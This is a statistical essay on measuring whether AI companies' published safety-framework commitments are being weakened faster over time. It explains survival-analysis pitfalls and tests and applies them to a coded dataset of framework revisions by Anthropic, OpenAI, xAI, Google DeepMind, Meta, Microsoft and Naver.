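pooled hazard = *w* × fragile hazard + (1 − *w*) × sturdy hazard

The pooled hazard falls as *w* shrinks. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) suggests that this could explain why released prisoners seem less likely to reoffend as time passes. Some may have reformed and others not, with each group's risk staying constant.

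How fast the pooled hazard falls depends on how much the commitments' hazards differ. *Mortgage Burnout and Selection Effects in Heterogeneous Cox Hazard Models* (2026), which studies pools of home loans, shows that selection lowers the pooled hazard at a rate equal to the variance of the survivors' hazards. If half of a group has a hazard of 0.5 per year and half has 0.1, the variance is 0.04, so the pooled hazard starts at 0.30 and initially falls by 0.04 per year.

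Ageing has to be faster than that to be visible at first. Suppose that every commitment in this group does wear out, and that its hazard rises by 0.02 each year:

| Age in years | Fragile hazard | Sturdy hazard | Fragile share of survivors | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 40% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 31% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 23% | 0.25 |
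| 4 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 17% | 0.25 |

All the commitments become riskier to rely on as they age, but an analyst who saw only the last column would conclude the opposite. The pooled hazard will start to rise once few fragile commitments are left, but Vaupel and Yashin warn that a short observation period may show only the earlier decline. This is a serious concern for AI commitments because the records begin in 2023.

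Selection can also reverse a comparison between cohorts. Suppose that half the promises in each of two cohorts are sturdy, with a hazard of 0.05. The fragile half has a hazard of 0.3 in the older cohort and 0.8 in the newer one. The newer cohort is worse, and its pooled hazard starts at 0.43, compared with 0.18 for the older cohort. But it loses its fragile promises so quickly that by age four its pooled hazard is 0.09, compared with 0.12 for the older cohort. Comparing whole survival curves avoids this mistake, because the curves include the early losses.

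### A changing mix that looks like acceleration

Selection within a group makes the hazard appear to fall. New commitments can have the opposite effect if more of them are fragile. Suppose that 5% of sturdy commitments and 30% of fragile ones end each year, and that these rates never change:

| Year | Sturdy in force | Fragile in force | Endings | Pooled yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 80 | 20 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 10% |
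| 2026 | 100 | 100 | 5 + 30 = 35 | 17.5% |

The pooled rate rises by three quarters even though it is correctly divided by commitment-years. It would still rise if companies had become more reliable. If only 4% of sturdy and 25% of fragile commitments ended in 2026, there would still be 29 endings among 200 commitments, or 14.5%. Vaupel and Yashin describe the same effect in growing populations, where the overall death rate can rise while the rate in every group falls.

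If the abandonment rate rises because companies are making flimsier promises, that is a real deterioration, but it is not evidence that companies have become quicker to abandon the same kind of promise.

Laws can also change the mix of commitments. If a law replaced 60 of the 100 sturdy commitments at the start of 2026, the remaining 140 would have 32 endings that year, a rate of 23%, even though the risk to each of them had not changed. Vaupel and Yashin found the same effect with causes of death. Reducing one cause can change the observed rate of another in the population, even when the two are independent for each person.

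The remedy is to record each commitment's type when it joins the list, estimate a rate for each type, and combine the rates using the same mix every year. With the 2024 mix of 80% sturdy and 20% fragile commitments, the constant rates give 10% in both years, and the apparent acceleration disappears. The improved rates give 8.2% for 2026, which correctly shows that companies became more reliable.

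The types must be ones a coder could have assigned on the day the company made the promise, based on features such as its subject, whether it is conditional, and how strongly it is worded. Labelling promises "fragile" after they fail would make the result circular. Splitting the list also leaves less data for each estimate. Three endings among eight commitments are too few to estimate separate rates for even two types. Unrecorded differences between commitments will still distort the pooled hazard within each type.

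## Testing for a rising rate when few commitments have ended

The four meanings of "faster" need different tests, because each makes a different comparison:

| Reading | What to compare | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Endings per calendar year, early and late | Binomial or Laplace test on calendar time |
| Calendar | Endings per commitment-year, early and late | The same tests on commitment-years |
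| Ageing | Lifetimes on one list | Likelihood-ratio test of Weibull *k* = 1 |
| Cohort | Survival curves of older and newer commitments | Log-rank test with permutation |

Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Analysts usually reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%. Unless noted otherwise, the p-values below are one-sided, so only a rise counts as extreme. Using one-sided p-values is fair if the analyst decided to look for a rise before seeing the data.

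### Comparing two periods

The simplest test splits the record at a date and checks whether surprisingly many endings came after it. Let *T*₁ and *T*₂ be the commitment-years before and after the split. If the hazard never changed, each ending had a *T*₂/(*T*₁ + *T*₂) chance of falling in the later period. Given the total number of endings, the analyst uses the binomial distribution to find the probability of at least as many late endings as were observed.

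If the early and late periods have equal commitment-years and the rate is constant, each ending is equally likely to fall in either period. If all six endings came late, the p-value is 1/64, or 0.016, which is fairly good evidence of a rising rate. If only five did, it is 7/64, or 0.11, which is weak evidence.

*Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (Pandey, Dang and colleagues, 2020) describes how Microsoft uses this test on its cloud computers. If failures are independent and occur at a steady rate, no other one-sided test with the same false-alarm rate is better at detecting a real increase. Microsoft counts interruptions per 100 machines per year, because the total would grow with the number of machines.

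A rising rate is harder to show when the list of commitments is growing, because more of the commitment-years fall in the later period. If three quarters of them do, six endings that all fall in that period give a p-value of 0.18. Even ten out of ten give 0.056, so no split of ten endings between the two periods would be significant at the 5% level.

### Using the dates of the endings

Splitting the record discards information, since an ending one day after the split counts the same as one two years later. The Laplace test uses the dates themselves. Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, explains the idea: if the rate is constant, the dates of a given number of events are scattered evenly over the observation window, so their average should be near the middle. For *n* endings at times *t*ᵢ in a window of length τ, the statistic is

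U = (Σtᵢ − nτ/2) / (τ√(n/12))

A positive U means the endings came late. If the rate is constant, U approximately follows the standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.645 is significant at 5%.

Suppose that six commitments end 0.9, 1.3, 2.0, 2.4, 2.7 and 3.0 years into a window of 3.2 years. The times add up to 12.3, while the expected total under a constant rate is 6 × 1.6 = 9.6. The divisor is 3.2 × √0.5, or 2.26, so U is 2.7/2.26, or about 1.2, and the p-value is about 0.12. A constant rate would produce a pattern at least this strong about one time in eight, even though the endings seem to come closer together over time.

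This calculation assumes that the same number of commitments was in force throughout. If the list was growing, the analyst should replace calendar time with cumulative commitment-years, which engineers call "total time on test". Say that 10 commitments were in force for the first 1.6 years and 30 for the rest, with new ones replacing any that ended. The clock then runs three times as fast in the second half:

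| Calendar years | Cumulative commitment-years |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 1.3 | 13 |
| 2.0 | 28 |
| 2.4 | 40 |
| 2.7 | 49 |
| 3.0 | 58 |
| 3.2 (end of window) | 64 |

The values for the six endings now add up to 197, against an expected 192. U is 0.11 and the p-value is 0.46, so the apparent acceleration came almost entirely from the growth of the list. The calendar-time version is still correct for testing whether endings are becoming more frequent overall, regardless of how many commitments are on the list.

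The Laplace test can also indicate a trend when events are only irregularly timed. According to *A Class of Tests for Trend in Time Censored Recurrent Event Data* (Kvaløy and Lindqvist, 2018), Lewis and Robinson noticed in 1974 that the test often indicated trends where none could exist, particularly when the gaps between events varied more than they would at a constant rate. To correct for this, they divided U by the coefficient of variation of the gaps (their standard deviation divided by their mean).

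With six endings, the remedy can do more harm than good. The gaps in the example are 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 years, with a coefficient of variation of 0.49. Dividing U by 0.49 doubles it to 2.4 and cuts the p-value to 0.007. For very small samples, Kvaløy and Lindqvist suggest shuffling the order of the gaps. Only 8 of the 180 distinct orders put the endings at least as late as the real order, which gives a p-value of 0.04. Both methods give lower p-values because they treat the gaps as naturally regular, which makes their gradual shortening more surprising. But six gaps are poor evidence of regularity, so the ordinary Laplace test is the safer default here.

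### Testing whether commitments wear out

The ageing reading concerns how long each commitment lasted, not the date it ended. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute, warns against confusing lifetimes with event dates. Some engineers use the name "Weibull process" for a model of event dates, even though it does not model lifetimes.

The usual test compares two Weibull curves, one with *k* fixed at 1 (a constant hazard) and one with *k* free. The analyst fits each curve to make the data as probable as possible, then doubles the difference between their log-likelihoods (the logarithms of those probabilities). If *k* is 1, the result approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

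The eight commitments A to H from the last section don't show a statistically significant rise in the hazard. The best-fitting *k* is 2.2, which would mean a quickly rising hazard. The log-likelihood is −7.32 with *k* free and −8.24 with *k* = 1. Twice the difference is 1.83, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The p-value is 0.18, or 0.09 in a one-sided test for a rising hazard.

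Estimates of *k* also tend to be too high in small samples. In *Maximum likelihood estimation of the Weibull distribution with reduced bias*, Makalic and Schmidt (2022) simulated lifetimes with a true *k* of 1. The average estimate was 1.17 with ten complete lifetimes, and 1.23 when only about three in ten had ended, as on a typical list of recent commitments. A simple correction brought the average back to 1.00, but individual estimates were still typically off by about 0.55. An uncorrected *k* of 1.2 may therefore result entirely from this bias rather than from wear.

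NIST says the chi-squared approximation is usually good even for small samples. *Bartlett and Bartlett-type corrections for censored data from a Weibull distribution* (2020), however, warns that the true false-alarm rate can be above or below the intended 5%. An analyst can avoid relying on the approximation by simulating thousands of lists with a constant hazard and the same follow-up limits as the real list. The p-value is then the share of simulated lists with a statistic of at least 1.83.

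### Comparing cohorts

The log-rank test compares survival curves. At each ending, the analyst calculates the newer cohort's share of the risk set, which is the number of endings expected in that cohort if both cohorts are equally durable. The test statistic is the newer cohort's actual number of endings minus the sum of these shares.

Suppose that A, B, C and D from the same list belong to a newer cohort and E, F, G and H to an older one. When A ends, four of the eight commitments at risk are in the newer cohort, so the expected number of endings in that cohort is 0.5. When C ends, two of the six at risk are in the newer cohort, so the expected number is 0.33. When E ends, no commitments from the newer cohort remain under observation, so the expected number is 0. The newer cohort therefore had two endings when 0.83 were expected, a difference of 1.17.

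To get a p-value, the analyst can shuffle the labels "newer" and "older" among the eight commitments and recalculate the difference each time. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight commitments "newer", and six of them give a difference of at least 1.17, so the p-value is 0.09. This shuffling, called a permutation test, works better than the usual normal approximation when groups are small. *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions* rejects that approximation for groups of very unequal size, especially if one has fewer than five members. In simulations from *More powerful logrank permutation tests for two-sample survival data* (2018), permutation kept the false-alarm rate closer to 5% than the corresponding approximation did.

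However, shuffling assumes that any commitment could have carried either label. This is a serious weakness here, because no new commitment could have been followed for 3.2 years as H was. *Accurate Computation of Survival Statistics in Genome-Wide Studies* explains that a "conditional" version of the test, which doesn't assume equal censoring, is preferred in clinical trials. This version takes the risk set at each ending as given. The chance that A's ending would fall in the newer cohort was 1/2, and the chance for C's was 1/3, so the chance of both is 1/6. This raises the p-value from 0.09 to 0.17.

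A small imbalance in follow-up may have little effect on the false-alarm rate. The simulations in *More powerful logrank permutation tests* included cases with 10% of one group censored and 20% of the other, and the permutation tests still gave false alarms about 5% of the time. But follow-up differs far more than that between a cohort from 2023 and one from 2025. *Studentized Permutation Method for Comparing Restricted Mean Survival Times with Small Sample* (2021) examined a related test that compares average survival up to a fixed time. In some settings, plain shuffling gave false-alarm rates as high as 7.7% or as low as 3.2%. For small samples, it recommends dividing the difference in average survival by its estimated standard error in every shuffle.

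The analyst can also follow both cohorts for the same length of time. In the example, every commitment still in force has at least 1.3 years of follow-up. If the analyst ignores everything after that age, the comparison is fair, but A's ending is the only one left and the p-value is 0.5.

### How often these tests would detect a real rise

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a change of a given size. With ten endings and equal commitment-years in each half, nine must be late to reach 5%, because eight give a p-value of 0.055. If the hazard doubled between the halves, each ending has a two-thirds chance of being late. The chance of at least nine late endings is then only about 10%:

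| Endings | Late endings needed | Chance of detecting a doubling | Chance of detecting a quadrupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 9% | 26% |
| 10 | 9 | 10% | 38% |
| 20 | 15 | 30% | 80% |

Detecting a doubling of the rate 80% of the time, a common target, takes roughly 50 to 55 independent endings. A test with ten endings would miss a doubling nine times out of ten, even though a change that large would be very important to anyone relying on these commitments.

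A null result from a handful of cases is therefore not evidence that commitments are stable. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, notes that a conventional p-value can only provide evidence against the null hypothesis, never for it. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, found the same mistake in large projects that repeat earlier experiments. Some of these projects counted a repeat as successful if neither it nor the original study found a significant effect, which anyone can achieve by making the samples small enough.

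The rate ratio, which is the later hazard divided by the earlier one, is more informative than the p-value alone when reported with its margin of error. If six of ten endings are late, the p-value is 0.38 and the ratio is 1.5. The ratio's 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 7, so the hazard could have fallen by more than half or risen sevenfold.

Halsey also recommends equivalence testing, which reverses the burden of proof. The analyst chooses in advance the smallest rise that would matter, such as a doubling, and tests whether the data rule it out. With ten endings, the test rejects a doubling at the 5% level only if three or fewer are late. If the hazard were constant, that would happen only 17% of the time, so ten endings are usually too few to establish either acceleration or stability.

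Researchers who study war have the same problem. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) reports that a large war began every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, but only every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. This difference could be chance. When Clauset simulated history with no underlying change, 62% of the simulations had a period at least as long with as few large wars. The "long peace", which many people see as a lasting change, would have to continue for about another 100 years to be distinguishable from chance. Clauset concludes that there may have been a change, but not a dramatic one.

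### When endings come in clusters

The target of 50 to 55 endings assumes that they are independent, but a single revision can produce that many. A rough way to adjust for this is to calculate an effective number of endings:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here *n* is the number of endings, *m* is the number of endings in each revision, and *r* measures how strongly the outcomes of commitments in the same revision are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If six revisions each end ten commitments, the 60 endings provide as much information as about 11 independent endings when *r* is 0.5, and as much as six when *r* is 1.

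Pandey and colleagues found that the binomial test can still be good at telling higher rates from lower ones when events don't follow its assumptions. But its p-values may be wrong in that case. If endings are clustered, a test with a stated false-alarm rate of 5% can have a true rate much higher than 5%.

The remedy is to shuffle whole revisions instead of individual endings. Suppose 40 commitments end, 14 in the first half of the record and 26 in the second, and the two halves have equal commitment-years. The binomial test gives a p-value of 0.04. But suppose the endings came from four revisions, two early ones with 6 and 8 endings and two late ones with 12 and 14. There are only six ways to choose which two revisions are late, and the real arrangement has the most late endings, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. This is the smallest p-value that two early and two late revisions can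 give.

Zhu used this method to test whether companies' narrative accounts of revisions omitted more changes than itemised lists did. Treating every change as independent gave a p-value of 0.10, while shuffling the labels of the eight revisions gave 0.13.

The number of possible shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. With three early and three late revisions, there are 20 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. With four of each, there are 70, and the minimum falls to 0.014. *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters* (Hagemann, 2019) presents an adjusted permutation test that works well with at least four clusters in one group and a similar number in the other.

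*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) reports that permutation tests also perform poorly when the clusters in one group are systematically larger or smaller than average. In Zhu's collection, revisions of safety frameworks range from one material change to 86. Comparing the share of commitments that each revision ended helps keep long documents from dominating the result, but an analyst should also check whether the result depends on any single revision.

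Shuffling revisions tests whether later ones do more damage, but not whether companies revise more often. To cover both, an analyst can calculate each company's hazard in the early and late periods and see whether it rose. If nothing changed, a rise and a fall are equally likely, so the analyst flips the direction of each company's change in every possible combination. If the hazard rose at all five companies, the p-value is 1/32, or 0.03. If there are only four companies and it rose at all of them, the p-value is 1/16, or 0.06. The analyst therefore needs at least five companies to get a p-value below 0.05, however many commitments each one made.

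Even different companies don't act fully independently. A new law or a rival's decision could lead several of them to revise their commitments in the same month. The hazard would really be higher that year, but a single shock isn't good evidence that it will keep rising.

### A Bayesian estimate

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution showing how plausible each rate ratio was before the data, and updates it with the data. The updated distribution can be used to calculate probabilities directly, such as the probability that the hazard has doubled. These probabilities depend on the prior, so it is best to report results for at least two priors.

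If the early and late periods have equal commitment-years and the rate ratio is *R*, the chance that an ending comes late is *q* = *R*/(1 + *R*). The beta distribution is a convenient prior for *q*. To update it, the analyst adds the number of late endings to its first parameter and the number of early endings to its second.

Under a neutral prior, Beta(1, 1), every value of *q* is equally likely, and there is a 50% chance that *R* is between one third and three. A sceptical prior, Beta(10, 10), suits someone who thinks large changes in corporate behaviour are rare. It gives a 95% chance that *R* is between about 0.4 and 2.5. Under both priors, a rise and a fall are equally likely.

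Suppose that eight of ten endings are late. The neutral prior becomes Beta(9, 3) and the sceptical one Beta(18, 12):

| Prior | Median rate ratio | 95% interval | Chance the hazard rose | Chance it at least doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.2 | 0.9 to 16 | 97% | 77% |
| Sceptical | 1.5 | 0.7 to 3.3 | 87% | 23% |

Both analysts should think the hazard probably rose, but they disagree about whether it doubled. When the answer depends this much on the prior, the data have not settled the question. The p-value for the same data is 0.055, and *Beyond ‘significance’* similarly argues that only more data can resolve trials with p-values between 0.05 and 0.10.

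A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. According to *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology*, a factor below 1/3 is evidence that an effect is absent, while a factor near 1 means that the data can't distinguish the hypotheses. If five of ten endings come early and five come late, the factor for a changed hazard against a constant one is 0.37 under the neutral prior and 0.81 under the sceptical one. Both are above 1/3, the first only slightly, so even an equal split of ten endings isn't enough evidence that the hazard is constant.

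These calculations also assume that commitments end independently of each other. If the ten endings came from three revisions, a Bayesian analyst who ignores this will be as overconfident as anyone else who does. A model can include a separate effect for each revision or company, but with so few of them, the results will depend heavily on the prior for how much those effects differ.

### How an analyst's choices can create a trend

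Many reasonable choices affect the result, and an analyst who makes them after seeing the data can find a trend that isn't there. The six endings from the Laplace example show how much the choice of method alone can matter:

| Analysis of the same six endings | p-value |
|---|---|
| Laplace test on commitment-years, if the list tripled halfway | 0.46 |
| Binomial test, split at the midpoint | 0.34 |
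| Binomial test, split just before the first ending | 0.14 |
| Laplace test on calendar time | 0.12 |
| Laplace test, with the window closed at the last ending | 0.06 |
| Shuffled gaps | 0.04 |
| Laplace test divided by the coefficient of variation | 0.007 |

The fifth analysis contains a mistake that is easy to make. When a promise has just failed, people tend to ask whether promises are failing faster, so the period they test ends with a failure because of how it was chosen. The proper correction is to leave that last failure out of the calculation, which raises the p-value from 0.06 to 0.18.

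Trying several cut dates also makes false alarms more likely. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel 2020) compares the sizes of wars before and after a chosen date, much as the binomial test compares endings. Suppose that ten commitments end over five years, that the hazard is constant and that each year has the same number of commitment-years. If the analyst fixes the cut date in advance at the end of one of the first four years, the test gives a false alarm at most 4.6% of the time. If the analyst tries all four dates and keeps the one that gives the strongest evidence of a rise, false alarms rise to 7.5%. They rise further if the analyst also tries several ending rules and clocks.

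The choice of denominator can reverse a finding. Clauset explains that some researchers divide the number of wars by the number of pairs of countries that could fight. Since the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of countries, the rate seems to fall even if wars are as frequent as ever. Similarly, if companies padded their safety frameworks with trivial promises they never had reason to break, those promises would add commitment-years and lower the measured hazard, even if companies abandoned their important promises as often as before.

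Other choices that can create or hide a trend include which companies to cover, how finely to split their documents, whether to count disputed breaches, and how many recent months to leave out. An analyst can keep all of these choices visible by taking the following steps:

1. Before looking at the dates of endings, list the reasonable options for each choice and name one combination as the main analysis. Three cut dates, two ending rules and two clocks, for example, give 12 combinations.

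2. Run every combination. For each one, report the number of endings and the exposure in each period (commitment-years or releases, depending on the clock), along with the rate ratio and its interval. A p-value alone would hide the difference between a precise estimate of no change and an estimate that is too vague to be useful.

3. Put all the results in one table, sorted by rate ratio, with the main analysis marked. If changing one choice reverses the result, name that choice next to the main finding.

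4. Don't count agreement among the combinations as independent confirmation, because they use mostly the same endings. Nine significant results out of 12 could all depend on one large revision.

5. To get a single p-value for the whole set, shuffle whole revisions or companies, rerun all 12 analyses on each shuffle, and record the smallest p-value each time. The overall p-value is the share of shuffles in which that smallest value is at least as low as the smallest one in the real data. This allows for the analyst's freedom to choose among the 12, but not for any analyses left out of the table.

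## A worked test on published safety frameworks

The best data for a test come from *Silent Revision*, in which Zhu compared successive versions of the companies' safety frameworks and recorded what happened to each commitment. Zhu included a commitment because it appeared in a framework, whether or not it later failed. Zhu studied how much companies disclose when they revise and did not test whether they are weakening commitments faster, but the tables and version dates are detailed enough to attempt that test.

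### How Zhu traced the commitments

The collection covers all twelve companies with frameworks. It has 43 framework files, nine companion documents such as Anthropic's compliance framework, and whatever each company published about its revisions. The files contain 19 pairs of consecutive labelled versions, and Zhu traced twelve of those pairs.

For each commitment in the older version of a pair, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether it was retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, or relocated to a companion document or a non-binding section. Zhu coded commitments that appeared only in the newer version as added. The twelve pairs produced 710 coded rows, including 536 commitments from older versions and 173 additions.

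A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed 244 rows individually. Three fresh runs of the same model then recoded everything, and Zhu re-examined the 249 rows on which any run disagreed. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty rows. For outcomes, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.91 to 0.92 between the fresh runs and the final codes, and 0.92 for each of the other two models. For whether the company had announced a change, alpha was only 0.59 and 0.60 for those two models, below the 0.667 minimum for tentative conclusions.

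The outcome codes are therefore consistent, but agreement among Claude models is limited evidence of accuracy because related models can make the same mistakes. Zhu was the only human coder. In the sample of fifty, the other two models classed 77% and 78% of changes to existing commitments as weakenings, compared with 85% in Zhu's final codes. Overcounting weakenings by that much wouldn't create a trend by itself, because it would raise the figures for both early and late revisions.

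### What changed, and what companies announced

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of them (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The share stays between 67% and 78% whichever company is left out. It falls to 70% if changes that weakened a commitment in one respect and strengthened it in another are excluded.

Most of these changes weakened commitments rather than removing them. In the eight pairs for which the company published some account of its revision, Zhu counted 148 weakenings, 31 removals and eight relocations. A test that counted only removals would have few cases to analyze.

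Companies seem to have described weakenings more vaguely than strengthenings, rather than omitting them more often. They failed to identify 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) in their accounts of the changes, compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). The rate was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight pairs, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time if either direction were equally likely. These figures count a change as unidentified if the company mentioned the general topic without saying what had changed. If such a mention is enough, the figures are 33% and 30%, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

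Under the stricter standard, companies did not announce 60% of all material changes, including additions, in revisions completed before 2026, and 67% in later ones. A list built from company announcements would therefore miss a somewhat larger share of the recent changes, which could hide a real acceleration.

### Before and after January 2026

The table lists the twelve traced pairs by the date of the newer version. In the table and the rest of this section, "weakened" includes removed and relocated commitments.

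| Revision | Newer version | Traced | Weakened | Share | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 73 | 47 | 64% | 22 |
| xAI, first to second draft | February 2025 | 42 | 1 | 2% | 0 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | April 2025 | 41 | 30 | 73% | 10 |
| xAI, second draft to full version | August 2025 | 42 | 17 | 40% | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 33 | 17 | 52% | 8 |
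| xAI, August to December version | December 2025 | 43 | 1 | 2% | 5 |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | February 2026 | 40 | 9 | 23% | 8 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 69 | 56 | 81% | 26 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 49 | 11 | 22% | 57 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 39 | 6 | 15% | 11 |
| xAI, December to June version | June 2026 | 48 | 24 | 50% | 10 |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | July 2026 | 17 | 11 | 65% | 9 |

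Zhu split the pairs at 1 January 2026, when California's law took effect, to see whether companies became more open. The same split gives a simple test for acceleration. Revisions completed before that date weakened 113 of 274 commitments (41%), and later revisions weakened 117 of 262 (45%).

That small rise depends on one pair of drafts. xAI published them ten days apart in February 2025, and the second weakened only one of 42 commitments. Without that pair, the earlier figure is 112 of 232, or 48%, which is higher than the later figure.

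The cut-off date matters just as much. xAI's revision of 30 December 2025, which weakened one of 43 commitments, counts toward the earlier period because it came two days before the cut-off. If the later period began on 30 December, the shares would be 48% in the earlier period and 39% in the later one.

The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell from 78% (113 of 144) to 72% (117 of 162), while the share of existing commitments that were weakened rose from 41% to 45%. These results are compatible because later revisions changed a larger share of existing commitments, and a larger share of those changes were improvements.

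### How often companies revise

The share weakened per revision is only half of a yearly rate. The other half is how often companies revise:

share weakened per year = revisions per framework-year × average share weakened per revision

A framework-year is one company's framework in force for one year. We can count framework-years from the date of each framework's first version in Zhu's collection to 3 September 2026, the day Zhu froze the codebook. We also count companies with no revisions.

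| | Before 2026 | 1 January to 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework-years | 15.2 | 8.0 |
| Labelled revisions | 9 | 10 |
| Revisions per framework-year | 0.59 | 1.24 |
| Average share weakened per traced revision | 39% | 43% |
| Share weakened per framework-year | 23% | 53% |

The averages of 39% and 43% give every revision equal weight, so they differ slightly from the pooled figures of 41% and 45%. By this calculation, the yearly rate more than doubled, almost entirely because revisions became more frequent. This is the best evidence in the data for acceleration, but there are three reasons to doubt it.

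The calculation assumes that the seven untraced revisions weakened commitments as much as the traced ones did, which is probably wrong. Zhu traced one of the seven, Anthropic's revision from 3.0 to 3.1, as a separate check, and it weakened only four of 60 existing commitments, or 7%. If Anthropic's other five untraced revisions were equally mild and Google DeepMind's first revision weakened half of its commitments, the yearly rate would rise from 20% to 35%, which is still a large increase but no longer a doubling.

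Anthropic also made five of the ten revisions in 2026. If revisions were independent and their frequency constant, there would be an 8% chance of at least ten of the 19 falling in 2026. For the other eleven companies, the frequency rose from 0.46 to 0.68 a year, and the chance of at least as many of their revisions falling in 2026 is 37% under the same assumptions. Anthropic's burst of revisions also stopped, as its policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 of 8 July as current. Extending the count to 2 December lowers Anthropic's 2026 frequency from 7.5 revisions a year to 5.5.

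The remaining problem is that a framework's age affects when it is revised. Seven of the twelve frameworks first appeared in February 2025, and companies often make their first revision after a year or so: Microsoft took 358 days, Anthropic 392, Meta 428 and OpenAI 484. Revisions would therefore have become more frequent in 2026 even if companies behaved exactly as before.

Comparing frameworks at the same age removes this effect. Every framework was followed for at least 563 days. Within 563 days of publication, three of the five companies that published in 2023 or 2024 had revised their frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), as had three of the seven that published in February 2025 (xAI, Microsoft and Meta). Twelve companies are too few to rule out a difference, but there is no sign that the newer frameworks were revised sooner.

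### Counting the time in force

Commitment-years would be a better denominator than framework-years, which give Naver's 17 commitments the same weight as Anthropic's 73. But the traced pairs alone aren't enough to count commitment-years fairly, and two shortcuts for doing so give opposite answers.

One shortcut counts much of the time in the wrong period. It multiplies the number of commitments in each older version by the time until its revision, and assigns the total to the period in which the revision came. This gives 113 weakenings in 191 commitment-years before 2026 and 117 in 232 afterward, so the calculated rate falls from 0.59 to 0.51 per commitment-year. Most of those 232 commitment-years passed before 2026 and belong in the earlier period.

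Moving them there gives 113 weakenings in 352 commitment-years for the earlier period, or 0.32 per commitment per year, and 117 in 70 commitment-years for the later one, or 1.67. The rate appears to have risen fivefold. This is also wrong, because the commitment-years for each framework are counted only up to the day of a revision. The count therefore leaves out the months after the latest revisions, every framework that was never revised, and the second version of OpenAI's framework, which was in force throughout the 2026 window. A proper count would need the number of commitments in every version, including the current ones. The documents are public, so another team could do this.

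Even the rate for a single revision depends on the date from which time is counted. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was 286 days old when version 3.0 replaced it, so 56 weakenings among 69 commitments amount to 1.04 per commitment-year, compared with 0.60 for the revision from 1.0 to 2.0. By this count, Anthropic seems to have weakened its commitments almost 75% faster in the later revision.

But versions 2.1 and 2.2 were intermediate updates, and a commitment carried over from version 2.0 was already 497 days old. If all 69 commitments dated from version 2.0, the rate for the second revision would fall by nearly half, to 0.60, and the acceleration would disappear. That figure is probably a little too low, because the 69 exclude any commitments that Anthropic dropped in version 2.1 or 2.2, while those that survived are counted over the whole period. Tracing those two small revisions would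 show how much of Anthropic's apparent acceleration is real.

### Testing revisions and companies

Zhu's 536 traced commitments come from only twelve revisions, so a test should shuffle whole revisions rather than individual commitments. The average share of commitments weakened was 39% in the early revisions and 43% in the late ones. There are 924 ways to label six of the twelve revisions "late", and 380 of them produce a gap at least this large in the same direction. The p-value is 0.41, so chance alone could easily produce such a gap.

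The test could only have detected a very large change. Because the shares range from 2% to 81%, the late average would have needed to be roughly 26 percentage points higher than the early one to be significant at the 5% level. The result is therefore weak evidence that revisions have stayed equally severe.

Different companies revised their frameworks in each period, so we compare each company with itself. Only three companies have traced revisions in both periods. The average share weakened rose from 64% to 81% at Anthropic and from 15% to 50% at xAI, but fell from 52% to 15% at Google DeepMind. If we keep the size of each change but let it be either a rise or a fall, there are eight possible combinations. Four of them give a net rise at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is 0.5. Even if the share had risen at all three companies, the p-value would have been 0.125.

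Using the yearly rate lets the test compare more companies, because a company with no revisions in a period has a rate of zero. If the untraced revisions weakened nothing, apart from the 7% in Anthropic's version 3.1, the rate rose at five companies (Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver), fell at two (OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and stayed at zero at five. Flipping the signs of the seven changes in every combination gives a p-value of 0.08.

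This result is suggestive, but it has the same problem with framework age. Meta and Microsoft count as increases because their frameworks weren't yet a year old when 2026 began. The p-value also depends on Google DeepMind's first revision, which nobody has traced. If that revision weakened half of the company's commitments, the p-value rises to 0.13.

### What the traced pairs leave out

Six of the seven pairs missing from Zhu's main table are Anthropic's, and the other is Google DeepMind's first revision. Anthropic published marked-up copies of five of its six, showing every edit. Those revisions were fully disclosed, so tracing them would have added little to a study of disclosure. But leaving them out biases a study of endings toward large rewrites. Zhu did trace one of them, and adding it lowers the pooled share for 2026 from 45% to 38%, below the share for earlier revisions.

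The five companies that had never issued a new labelled version contribute 8.4 of the 23.3 framework-years. Leaving them out would raise the estimated frequency from 0.59 to 0.88 revisions a year before 2026 and from 1.24 to 2.13 afterward. A company that never revises its framework may be keeping its promises or may have stopped paying attention to them.

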